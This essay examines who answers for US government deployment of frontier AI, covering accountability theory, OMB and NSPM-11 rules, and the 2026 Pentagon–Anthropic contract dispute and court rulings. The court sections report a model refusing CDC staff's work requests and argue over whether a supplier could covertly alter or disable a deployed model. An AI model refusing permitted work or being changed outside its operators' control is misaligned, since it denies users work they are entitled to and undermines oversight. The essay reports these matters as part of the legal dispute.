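# Who answers for government decisions to deploy frontier AI

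## Who decides, who advises and what being answerable means

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Private companies build nearly all of them, and governments pay for access and use them for everything from routine letters to intelligence analysis. A deployment is high-stakes if error or abuse can deprive people of life, liberty or livelihood, or harm national security. People disagree about who should approve such deployments and who should have to answer for them afterwards. Some would leave the decision to the elected president or prime minister and their appointees. Others want the legislature to approve the most dangerous uses, independent officials inside government to have the power to stop them, or the companies that build the models to be allowed to set their own limits.

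The stakes depend more on how a model is used than on the model itself. A model that summarises meeting notes in one office can help decide asylum claims in another. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) bases the current rules for American civilian agencies on that idea. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how to manage money and technology. Under his memorandum, a use is "high-impact" when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including patient diagnosis, crime forecasts, asylum assessments and the detection of benefit fraud. A use can be high-impact even if a human checks the output.

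That memorandum does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to apply its risk checks. The main document for both is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in which President Trump ordered agencies to give national security staff the most advanced frontier models without delay. NSPM-11 defines "steerability" and "controllability" but not "frontier".

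When a government uses AI, it is a customer and an operator rather than a regulator of what companies build and sell. The subject here is the government's own use. Vought keeps the two roles separate by excluding from his memorandum any rule-making about AI use outside government. Still, the two kinds of policy often arrive together. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* (2026) noted that NSPM-11 came out in the same week as an executive order on voluntary reviews of companies' frontier models. The roles also overlap in contracts, because a large customer's terms can change what a supplier is willing to build.

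### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the loose sense in which politicians use the word, often as a synonym for good government, and it allows an observer to check whether accountability exists in a given case. The forum might be a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. It need not be the actor's boss, since a court can judge an official whom it neither appointed nor instructed.

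Suppose a benefits department buys a frontier model to flag disability claims that look fraudulent, and payments stop while staff look into each flagged claim. In the first month the model flags 900 honest claimants, and some of them miss their rent. A legislative committee summons the deputy secretary who approved the system. She has to describe and defend what the department did. The committee asks why she let payments stop before a person had looked at the file. It concludes that she was careless, and it can cut the programme's budget or press her superior to dismiss her. All the elements of being answerable are present, and they would still be present if the committee had found her conduct reasonable and taken no action.

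If any one element is missing, the relation is no longer accountability. Publishing the department's error rates is transparency, which Bovens treats as a precondition of accountability, because publication alone does not bring the figures before a particular forum for examination. Consulting disabled people's groups before the launch is participation, and it happens too early to be an account of anything. Scholars disagree about the last element. Some think that reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of consequences, since without it an official is only passing on information. His requirement is fairly easy to meet, though. Bad publicity can count, and so can the findings of an ombudsman who has no power to enforce them, because a parliament may act on those findings.

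The test is useful on official documents such as the White House memorandum on national security AI. Under the memorandum's paragraph on accountability, commanders, directors and agency heads remain "responsible and accountable" for keeping AI use within the law and the constitution. That paragraph identifies actors and a duty but no forum. The memorandum's opening refers to an unbroken chain of command and accountability that begins with the democratic process, so presumably each official answers to the one above, and the president to the voters. Whether that is enough is one of the main disputes between the camps.

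### The problem of many hands

The invented committee had an easy task, because one person had plainly made the decision. Government seldom works like that. When many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it becomes hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) named this difficulty the problem of many hands.

In the benefits department, a programme manager asked for faster fraud checks. The supplier's engineers suggested the score at which the model would flag a claim. A testing team tried the model on last year's files, which contained few claims of the kind that later went wrong. A lawyer approved the letters to claimants, and the deputy secretary signed a summary of these steps. Their combined actions stopped 900 people's income, although each person's part was defensible.

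Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, finds two obvious responses inadequate. Blaming individuals tends to punish people who could not have prevented the harm, or lets a senior figure "take responsibility" without facing consequences. Blaming only the organisation treats everyone in it as equally guilty or equally innocent. He still thinks individual responsibility extends further than officials like to admit. A person bears some of it if their act or omission helped to cause the outcome and did not result from excusable ignorance or compulsion. He rejects the common excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because everyone else involved could use it too, leaving nobody responsible. Ignorance is no excuse either when a competent official should have expected mistakes of that kind. To be responsible, the deputy secretary did not need to foresee these 900 cases, only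 that a fraud detector pushed to work quickly would wrongly flag honest people.

Even so, the faults that can be traced to individuals often don't account for all the harm. Thompson proposes that after a failure, an organisation should name particular people as overseers, with a duty to watch how decisions are made and to change the process or recommend changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if the same weakness causes harm again. He wants these overseers to be independent and well informed, but concedes that these aims conflict, since overseers gain inside knowledge by being close to the people they watch.

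Investigators do not always want to blame individuals. Thompson gives the example of the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which chose not to. One of its co-chairs later explained that listing culprits would have broken up the commission.

### Who is who in the United States

American law distinguishes the people involved in a government decision to deploy frontier AI by how they were appointed. Halstead, in Senate testimony on the influence of presidential advisers, cites the Appointments Clause of the Constitution, under which the president nominates "Officers of the United States" and the Senate votes on them, unless Congress provides a simpler route for lesser posts. Stiff, testifying for the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises Congress, says Senate confirmation is the default for officers but some do not need it. Congress can also require confirmation because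 of a post's powers rather than its title. A 2021 law on special envoys, special advisers and similar posts required it whenever the holder would exercise "significant authority" under federal law.

Advisers without such authority need no vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Advising the President* (2018) describes staff the president hires under a broad statute, temporary experts who keep their outside careers, members of advisory committees, and friends the president phones for advice. Those friends hold no office, so the ethics rules for government employees do not apply to them.

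| Position | Who appoints | What the holder may legally decide | To whom the holder answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Voters, through the Electoral College | Directs the executive branch and commands the armed forces, within the law | Voters; Congress, through money and impeachment; courts, on legality |
| Department head | President, with a Senate vote | What statutes assign to the department, including most uses of AI | President, who can dismiss; Congress; courts |
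| Other Senate-confirmed officer, such as an under secretary | President, with a Senate vote | What a statute or the department head assigns to the post | Department head and president; Congress |
| White House staff | President alone | Nothing in their own name; they advise and pass on directives | President; Congress hears them only occasionally |
| Special government employee, a temporary official limited to 130 days a year | President or an agency | Depends on the post; nothing, if the post is White House adviser | The appointing official; a lighter set of ethics rules applies |
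| Outside advisory committee | President, an agency or Congress sets it up | Nothing; it recommends | The official or body it advises |
| Chief AI officer | Agency head | May certify pilots and waive risk checks for particular uses | Agency head; must report waivers to OMB |

Some people move between these roles or hold two at once. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) describes how the investor David Sacks went from White House AI adviser to co-chair of the president's outside council on science and technology. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, also sits on the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force that will report to the president and his chief of staff, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). A senator can summon Michael as a Pentagon official, but his task force work falls under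 that separate reporting line. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Advisers’ Testimony Before Congressional Committees* finds that White House staff themselves have occasionally testified, sometimes about policy and sometimes about personal misconduct.

Parliamentary systems such as those of the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands start from ministerial responsibility. A minister answers to parliament for what the department does, including decisions that officials or advisers made in the minister's name. Bovens notes that the consequences depend on unwritten rules and can go as far as a call to resign. The convention lets parliament question a minister about a decision that someone else may have made.

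### From a stated need to a running system

A deployment rarely has a single moment of decision. In an American civilian agency it runs roughly as follows, with some overlap between steps.

The official who runs a programme states the need, and a superior or the budget office approves the request. Somebody must also decide whether the use is high-impact. The fraud detector in the invented case is on Vought's list, so the department must treat it as high-impact unless an official explains in writing to the chief AI officer why the definition does not fit. On a large purchase, a senior official may then choose the supplier, but a contracting officer, a civil servant with written authority to commit public money, signs the contract that binds the government.

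Before the system touches government data, a senior manager, the authorising official, signs an authorisation to operate and so accepts the security risk of running it. Vought treats this separately from whether the AI is fit for its purpose, so a system can be authorised without having been tested on real claims. The agency is responsible for that testing. If the supplier will not give access to the model's inner workings, agency staff may put questions to the model and study the answers, or send test data to the supplier and get results back. The agency also writes an impact assessment, and an internal reviewer who took no part in development comments on it. The reviewer can record objections but has no veto under the memorandum.

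The terms of use settle what the agency may do with the model and what the supplier may forbid. The contracting officer signs these too, usually with lawyers' help, but others write much of the wording. Suppliers bring usage policies that list prohibited uses. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to include the administration's rules on ideological bias in contracts for language models. In national security, the White House tells agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can switch off, degrade or materially alter a model without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon's break with the AI company Anthropic began over the terms of use.

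Someone then accepts the remaining risk. Vought requires that person to sign and tells agencies to place the power to accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level", ideally with an official who answers for the programme's results. The rule identifies who accepted the risk, much as Thompson would want, and that person probably knows the work. But a mid-level manager may have to sign for a system that people far above wanted and that the manager could hardly have refused.

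Once the system is running, the programme's managers monitor it, and the agency must stop using a high-impact system that fails the required checks. A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt from most of these checks if the chief AI officer certifies it.

National security agencies follow separate rules. The White House orders them, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that show a pattern of conduct that conflicts with its policy. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year but must personally report it in writing to the president's assistants for national security and for science and technology. Neither post requires Senate confirmation, although its holder may also hold an office that does.

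### How an adviser can settle the outcome

None of these forms has a line for a White House adviser. The clearest official explanation is *Declaration of Joshua Fisher* (Fisher, 2025), a sworn statement in a lawsuit that several states brought over Elon Musk's role in the cost-cutting drive known as the Department of Government Efficiency. Fisher, who ran the White House Office of Administration, stated that Musk had no authority to make government decisions and, like other senior advisers, could only "advise the President and communicate the President's directives". Yet Trump had announced that Musk would "lead" the department, as the newspaper Dawn noted, and Fortune (2025) reported that nobody seemed sure who was running it.

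The second half of Fisher's formula, about communicating directives, matters as much as the first. In the benefits department example, an adviser might ring the deputy secretary a week before the launch and say that the president wants the system live by the first of the month. She cannot easily tell whether the president said so, said something vaguer, or has never heard of the system. If she signs, the file will record her signature but not the call. When the committee summons her, she can mention the adviser, but by Thompson's criteria she still bears part of the blame because she could have refused or asked for the order in writing. The adviser also helped cause the harm, but he doesn't have to answer to the committee unless it can get him to appear.

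An adviser can also decide without signing anything, by running the meetings. The Congressional Research Service describes an old Justice Department opinion about an informal adviser who had begun to organise and chair meetings of government officials on one issue and to coordinate their work. The department's lawyers concluded that he was no longer just a friend giving advice and should receive a formal designation, which would subject him to ethics rules. Because the question was about conflicts of interest, their remedy gave Congress no say.

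An adviser can also act even earlier, by shaping the rules that later decisions must follow. NSPM-11 assigns OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems to write the policy for AI in national security systems. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), the committee's members are the Pentagon, the director of national intelligence, OMB and the National Security Agency, each acting through a technology official or deputy. A member of the National Security Council staff, who is a White House adviser, chairs the committee. The chair can shape which uses will need a test or a report without having to sign off on any deployment.

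## How the Pentagon broke with Anthropic and what two courts made of it

Governments rarely explain in public why they accept or reject an AI supplier's terms. The Pentagon had to, because Anthropic sued it in two courts and the government filed its record of the decision, including emails, on a public docket. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. The people who made these decisions held office and put them in writing, sometimes on social media, unlike the telephone adviser in the benefits example.

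### A contract with two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, since 2024. After vetting the company for 18 months, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency cleared it for work at the Top Secret level. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, arranged to offer Claude to all three branches.

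National security staff used a separate version, Claude Gov, under a looser usage policy than that for ordinary customers. The policy allowed them to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. According to Lin, the Pentagon did not consider the bans a security risk before the dispute.

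In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause opening the model to "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and their subcontractors. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December.

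Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might do. He also thought AI had made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to deal with, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

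On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued a memorandum on AI strategy that required an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Such a term lets the government use a model for any purpose the law permits, with no further limits from the supplier. For example, if no statute forbids analysts to combine lawfully obtained records on millions of Americans, they could use the model to do it even if the supplier objected. The memorandum extended a demand on one company to all of them. It also left Michael with little to offer in the talks, although he kept exchanging drafts.

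### The ultimatum and the posts

The argument soon reached the newspapers. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI abuses in democracies, and on 12 February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Reporters quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and who would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from certain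 government systems, and would stop it from working with the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later found these threats hard to reconcile, since using the Act would treat the company as essential to national security, while the designation would treat it as a danger.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. But he said some uses were beyond what the technology could do safely.

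At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but he gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He went further than the president and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Neither man cited a statute for these orders.

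Other agencies obeyed quickly. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its shared platform that day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff received internal messages telling them to cancel everything with the company, citing the president's order. On Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model, and on Monday Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products. In court the agencies described these steps as internal housekeeping decisions about which optional AI tools to use. Lin did not accept that description, because one agency after another had announced that it was carrying out the president's order.

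### Four pages written after the announcement

Michael wrote the four-page risk assessment on Monday 2 March, one working day after Hegseth had announced the result. He wrote that AI models are acutely vulnerable to manipulation and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also described how he thought a manageable negotiation had become an unacceptable threat. By his account, Anthropic had insisted on limits stricter than the law and asked for a part in approving operations, then behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press" and questioned the use of its technology during active operations.

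The under secretary for acquisition and the department's chief information officer jointly recommended the designation, and Hegseth signed it on 3 March. Their file contained little else except a due diligence report that a contractor had produced on 26 February, and Lin found no evidence in that report for the risks Michael described.

Michael was still negotiating with the company he was assessing. On the morning of 4 March, after the designation had been signed, he emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close here". That day, Anthropic received Hegseth's letter informing it of the designation. On 5 March the chief information officer gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems.

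### What the two statutes require

Hegseth used two laws at the same time. Congress passed one of them, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it feared that suppliers might slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into the Pentagon's systems. The law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command or weapons, but gives him no power over other agencies' purchases.

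He must first consult procurement and other relevant officials, then determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also notify the appropriate committees of Congress and explain which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. The Pentagon's own regulations also require a joint recommendation from specified officials, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The statute gives the supplier no right to a hearing beforehand, and Lin suggested this was probably because Congress was thinking mainly of foreign adversaries.

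The other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), and the head of any executive agency may use it. Its steps are similar, except that the supplier normally has 30 days to object before the agency head decides. The agency's chief acquisition and information officers first make a joint recommendation, and the agency notifies the supplier. After the supplier has had its chance to object, the agency head makes a written determination, which again addresses whether the action is necessary and whether less intrusive measures are available, and notifies Congress. In an urgent case, the agency head may act first and hear the supplier's objections later.

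In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) listed a notice it received on 4 March and a determination, dated 3 March, that did not arrive until 19 March. By then the company had sued. The Pentagon later considered Anthropic's objections and reaffirmed its decision on 3 June. Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that the company filed a second petition in case the first no longer covered the matter.

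Challenges under the two laws also go to different courts. Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, on the legal site Lawfare, that a supplier excluded under FASCSA has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic did so on 9 March and, on the same day, challenged the § 3252 designation and both posts before Lin in California.

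Hegseth sent identical letters to six congressional committees. He repeated the statute's phrase that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but did not name any measure he had considered or give a reason for rejecting one. One obvious alternative was to end the Pentagon's use of Claude under ordinary procurement law, with the help Amodei had offered. Government lawyers later argued that this would not have dealt with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Michael had not mentioned that problem in his memo, and Lin pointed out that the ordinary rules for excluding companies already cover many subcontracts.

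The committees asked for nothing more. Lin would not infer from their silence that a proper letter would have made no difference.

### What each side argued

The government's lawyers first argued that a new version of a model might contain a change that the Pentagon's testers missed, because models are opaque and their maker decides during training what they will refuse. Lawfare reported from the hearing before Lin that the government was worried about undisclosed guardrails that enforced the company's private morality and could endanger soldiers and civilians.

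They gave three examples. In 2025 Claude had refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a software supplier. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. A commander could reasonably object to that arrangement, even if Anthropic answered quickly.

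The government denied punishing Anthropic for speaking. Its lawyers argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly, and that officials were unlikely to have kept negotiating if they had wanted revenge. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. In a statement after Lin's ruling, it argued that a company may decline the military's business but cannot become embedded in the military's systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

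Anthropic answered that the Pentagon had accepted the same two bans since it began using Claude. It said that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested every new version before use. CDC staff had been using the commercial version, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic had worked with them to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to Claude's part in the military operation. The company also argued that the government was contradicting itself, because the Pentagon wanted up to six more months of service from a supplier it had just called a danger to national security.

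Outside groups mostly supported Anthropic. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief for the company, as did employees of OpenAI and Google and a group of Catholic theologians. Former senior national security officials, whose lawyers included the law professor Harold Hongju Koh, filed in March on the request to suspend the designation and again in April on the merits. The imbalance shows how widely the case alarmed people who deal with the Pentagon, but it had little bearing on the meaning of a 2018 statute.

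### Two rulings a month apart

The courts disagreed on almost every question they shared.

| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the exclusion | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (FASCSA) |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| What did the CDC's trouble show? | A problem with the commercial version, later resolved | That Claude could refuse the government's tasks |
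| Why did Hegseth act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was a hearing needed first? | Yes, since nothing was urgent | No, prompt notice and a later chance to object were enough |
| Outcome | Designation and Hegseth's order set aside, permanent injunction | Exclusion upheld |

Lin had provisionally blocked the posts and the § 3252 designation on 26 March. In August she gave Anthropic judgment on most of its claims, starting with free speech. She concluded from the officials' own writing that the company's public criticism had been a substantial motive for the government's acts. Hegseth had complained of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had treated statements to the press as part of the risk.

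The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the criticism, and Lin held that it had failed to do so. The bans had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling Anthropic untrustworthy. In another filing, the government's lawyers had argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. Lin reasoned that if this were true, signing the clause on 27 February would not have protected the company. The continuing talks also suggested to Lin that officials would have made a quiet deal with Anthropic once they had punished it in public.

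On due process, she ruled that the government owed Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before damaging its reputation and taking away its right to compete for federal work, unless the matter was urgent. She saw no urgency, because the Pentagon itself decides when a new model goes into its systems. A reply would also have been useful, because Michael's main fear, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, rested on a misunderstanding that the company could easily have cleared up.

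Lin also found that Hegseth had breached § 3252. The statute concerns covert acts by an adversary, but Anthropic had stated its refusal openly. The wrong official had also assessed the risk. Michael explained that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office that job, but he did not claim that anyone had amended the regulation. The government called such lapses harmless. Lin disagreed, because Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information.

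The government's reasons kept changing. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he cited only the risk from future updates. By the summer the government's lawyers said that access to a running model was not the Pentagon's real concern. These changes and the haste of the process persuaded Lin that the official explanation was a pretext. The government did not defend Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all ties with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute authorised it.

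Anthropic argued that Trump had no authority, from Congress or the Constitution, to order every agency to stop using a particular company's products. Lin rejected this separation-of-powers claim because Anthropic had mentioned some procurement statutes only in passing, and in American law a complaint that the president exceeded a statute is not by itself a constitutional claim. The ruling therefore did not hold that a president lacks the power to give such an order. The nine agencies that had issued final orders against Anthropic, including the Pentagon, still lost because the president's order was retaliatory and had come without due process.

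### Why the appeals court saw it differently

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary and docket, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court management of the Pentagon's AI supply during an active military conflict. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

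Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Rao joined him. The statutory dispute was over a few words. Section 3252 is about an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, maliciously add something unwanted to it or "otherwise subvert" it. FASCSA's definition covers a person who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product, as quoted in the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic argued that because "manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts, it should also mean a hostile act. The majority read the word more broadly, to include acts by a supplier that means no harm.

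That reading makes the CDC's experience relevant. Lin read § 3252 as requiring malice, so the experience barely mattered, because nobody at Anthropic had meant to obstruct the agency. If malice is unnecessary, it is enough that Claude had refused a government user's request and might do so again. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's reasoning that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contract terms by training the model. The Pentagon could therefore worry that a critical defence system would "fail to engage". The majority also cited the dispute over whether the terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation.

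On this point the courts did not directly contradict each other. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority did not dispute Lin's view that § 3252 requires a bad motive, or her finding that Anthropic had none. The majority also held the Pentagon to a lower standard, requiring only that Hegseth's determination be reasonable and resolving ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

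Both courts applied the same First Amendment, so statutory wording cannot explain their split on free speech. The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had been harmed, but found no causal link between the two. In its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company had refused an essential contract term. The split may partly reflect what each court was reviewing. Lin was reviewing the two posts, which included insults and a ban on private business, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. But both courts were judging the same secretary's motives in the same week, and it's hard to see how both accounts can be right.

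The disagreement over a prior hearing was about whether the Pentagon had time to hold one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had to move quickly and, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted, pointed out that war with Iran began within days of the dispute. But the Pentagon kept using Claude Gov after the designation, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency. The majority described this continued use as limited, but the firm doubted that.

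Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA required the same kind of malicious intent as § 3252. She wrote that Congress had wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. In her view, a contractor would in future have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

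Her concern about the law's reach has some merit. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* suggests that agencies may now be able to use the statute against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with operational needs. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without enough protection would count as a supply chain risk. The majority would presumably answer that the agency head must still show that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would suffice. How much that requirement protects suppliers depends on how closely judges examine the agency head's findings, and in this case the majority readily accepted Hegseth's.

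### Where the litigation stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the dispute raised no legal questions of broad significance. Full-court rehearings are rare, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling make one more likely here.

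In California, the government had appealed Lin's provisional March order, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's August judgment led to a permanent injunction. The National Law Review, writing after the September decision, reported no further action in that case.

For now, agencies are barred from carrying out the president's order of 27 February, but the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own supply chain under FASCSA. The National Law Review advises contractors to treat that exclusion as binding. In mid-October, however, Steptoe noted that the Pentagon had still not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly.

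### What the judges did not review

Both courts examined whether Hegseth had the legal power to act, whether he followed the required steps and whether the evidence supported his reasons. Officials had to explain themselves and answer questions, and in California they lost, which amounts to accountability in Bovens's sense, at least for the departments involved. But neither court decided whether the Pentagon ought to use Claude, or any other model, for surveillance or in autonomous weapons. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier, and her ruling did not require it to keep or replace Claude. The D.C. Circuit considered balancing the risks of a new technology part of the secretary's job.

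Anthropic did not challenge Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January before Lin, although it is the rule most likely to affect how the Pentagon uses AI. Courts hear such disputes only if somebody with a grievance sues. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" has no reason to sue, and Hegseth had told Amodei that many others had never raised Anthropic's concerns. People whose records a model searches might have a reason, but they would probably never find out about the search.

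In April, a few weeks after the designation, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, Anthropic's newer model. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to deploy it. She treated those contacts as evidence that officials did not fear sabotage. The case did not require anyone to tell her whether deploying Mythos was a good idea or who had approved it.

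## The case for leaving the decision to the elected executive

The courts left open who ought to choose how the military uses AI, but President Trump had given his answer in the post that ordered agencies to stop using Claude. In a passage that Judge Lin quoted, he wrote that the decision about how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF" and the leaders he appoints. The tone was unusual, but Americans were defending a version of this position before they ratified the Constitution.

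### Why one elected person should decide

Recent defenders of this position begin their argument with elections. Three days before Hegseth's deadline, The Washington Times (2026) published an op-ed by Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI. He argued that elected leaders and their civilian appointees answer to voters for the use of force, while contractors do not. He pointed out that Ford built B-24 bombers in the Second World War without asking to review the target lists.

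Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, argued in a post quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* that a ban on autonomous weapons with an exception for defence is hard to apply, because somebody has to decide what counts as defensive. Protecting a carrier group might count, but perhaps not if the carriers have sailed up to a hostile coast. Such questions will keep coming up, and Luckey wants them answered by someone the public can vote out. He sells weapons to the Pentagon, but his point about definitions is still sound.

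Ben Thompson, the technology analyst who writes Stratechery, agrees with Luckey, but his own argument is about power. He argues that if AI becomes as important as nuclear weapons, no state will let a private company control it and set conditions on its use. In his view, such a company must accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy it or remove its chief executive. This is mainly a prediction about how governments behave, and it gives voters no particular reason to trust a government that gets its way.

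Even critics of the Pentagon accept part of the case. *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (Schneier on Security, 2026) grants that a department that routinely buys lethal products can reasonably demand AI that meets its needs.

These arguments make a stronger case against a company's veto than for leaving the decision to the president. Voters also elect Congress, and both Leamer and Ben Thompson give it a part in making the rules, so anyone who prefers the president to Congress needs a further reason.

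Alexander Hamilton's *The Federalist 70* (1788), part of a series urging New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution, makes two arguments for a single president over an executive council. The first is that one person can decide faster than a group, act more vigorously and keep secrets better. Hamilton accepted delay in a legislature, where disagreement often improves a law, but he thought delay in the executive only did harm, above all in war.

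Hamilton's other reason was what Dennis Thompson, almost two centuries later, named the problem of many hands. Any member of a council can claim that the others overruled him. Hamilton had seen this in New York, where the governor shared the power of appointment with a council. After some scandalous appointments, the governor blamed the council and the council blamed his nominations. Hamilton proposed making one person responsible for the decision.

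Hamilton's argument in the same essay is also a warning for presidents who rely on a few advisers. In Britain nobody could hold the king to account, so his councillors had to answer for the advice they gave. An American president answers for himself, and Hamilton thought a council around him was "almost always a cloak to his faults". He also thought a handful of powerful people were more dangerous than one, because they can pool their influence and the public watches each of them less closely. By his reasoning, an adviser's decision counts as the president's only if the president publicly takes responsibility for it.

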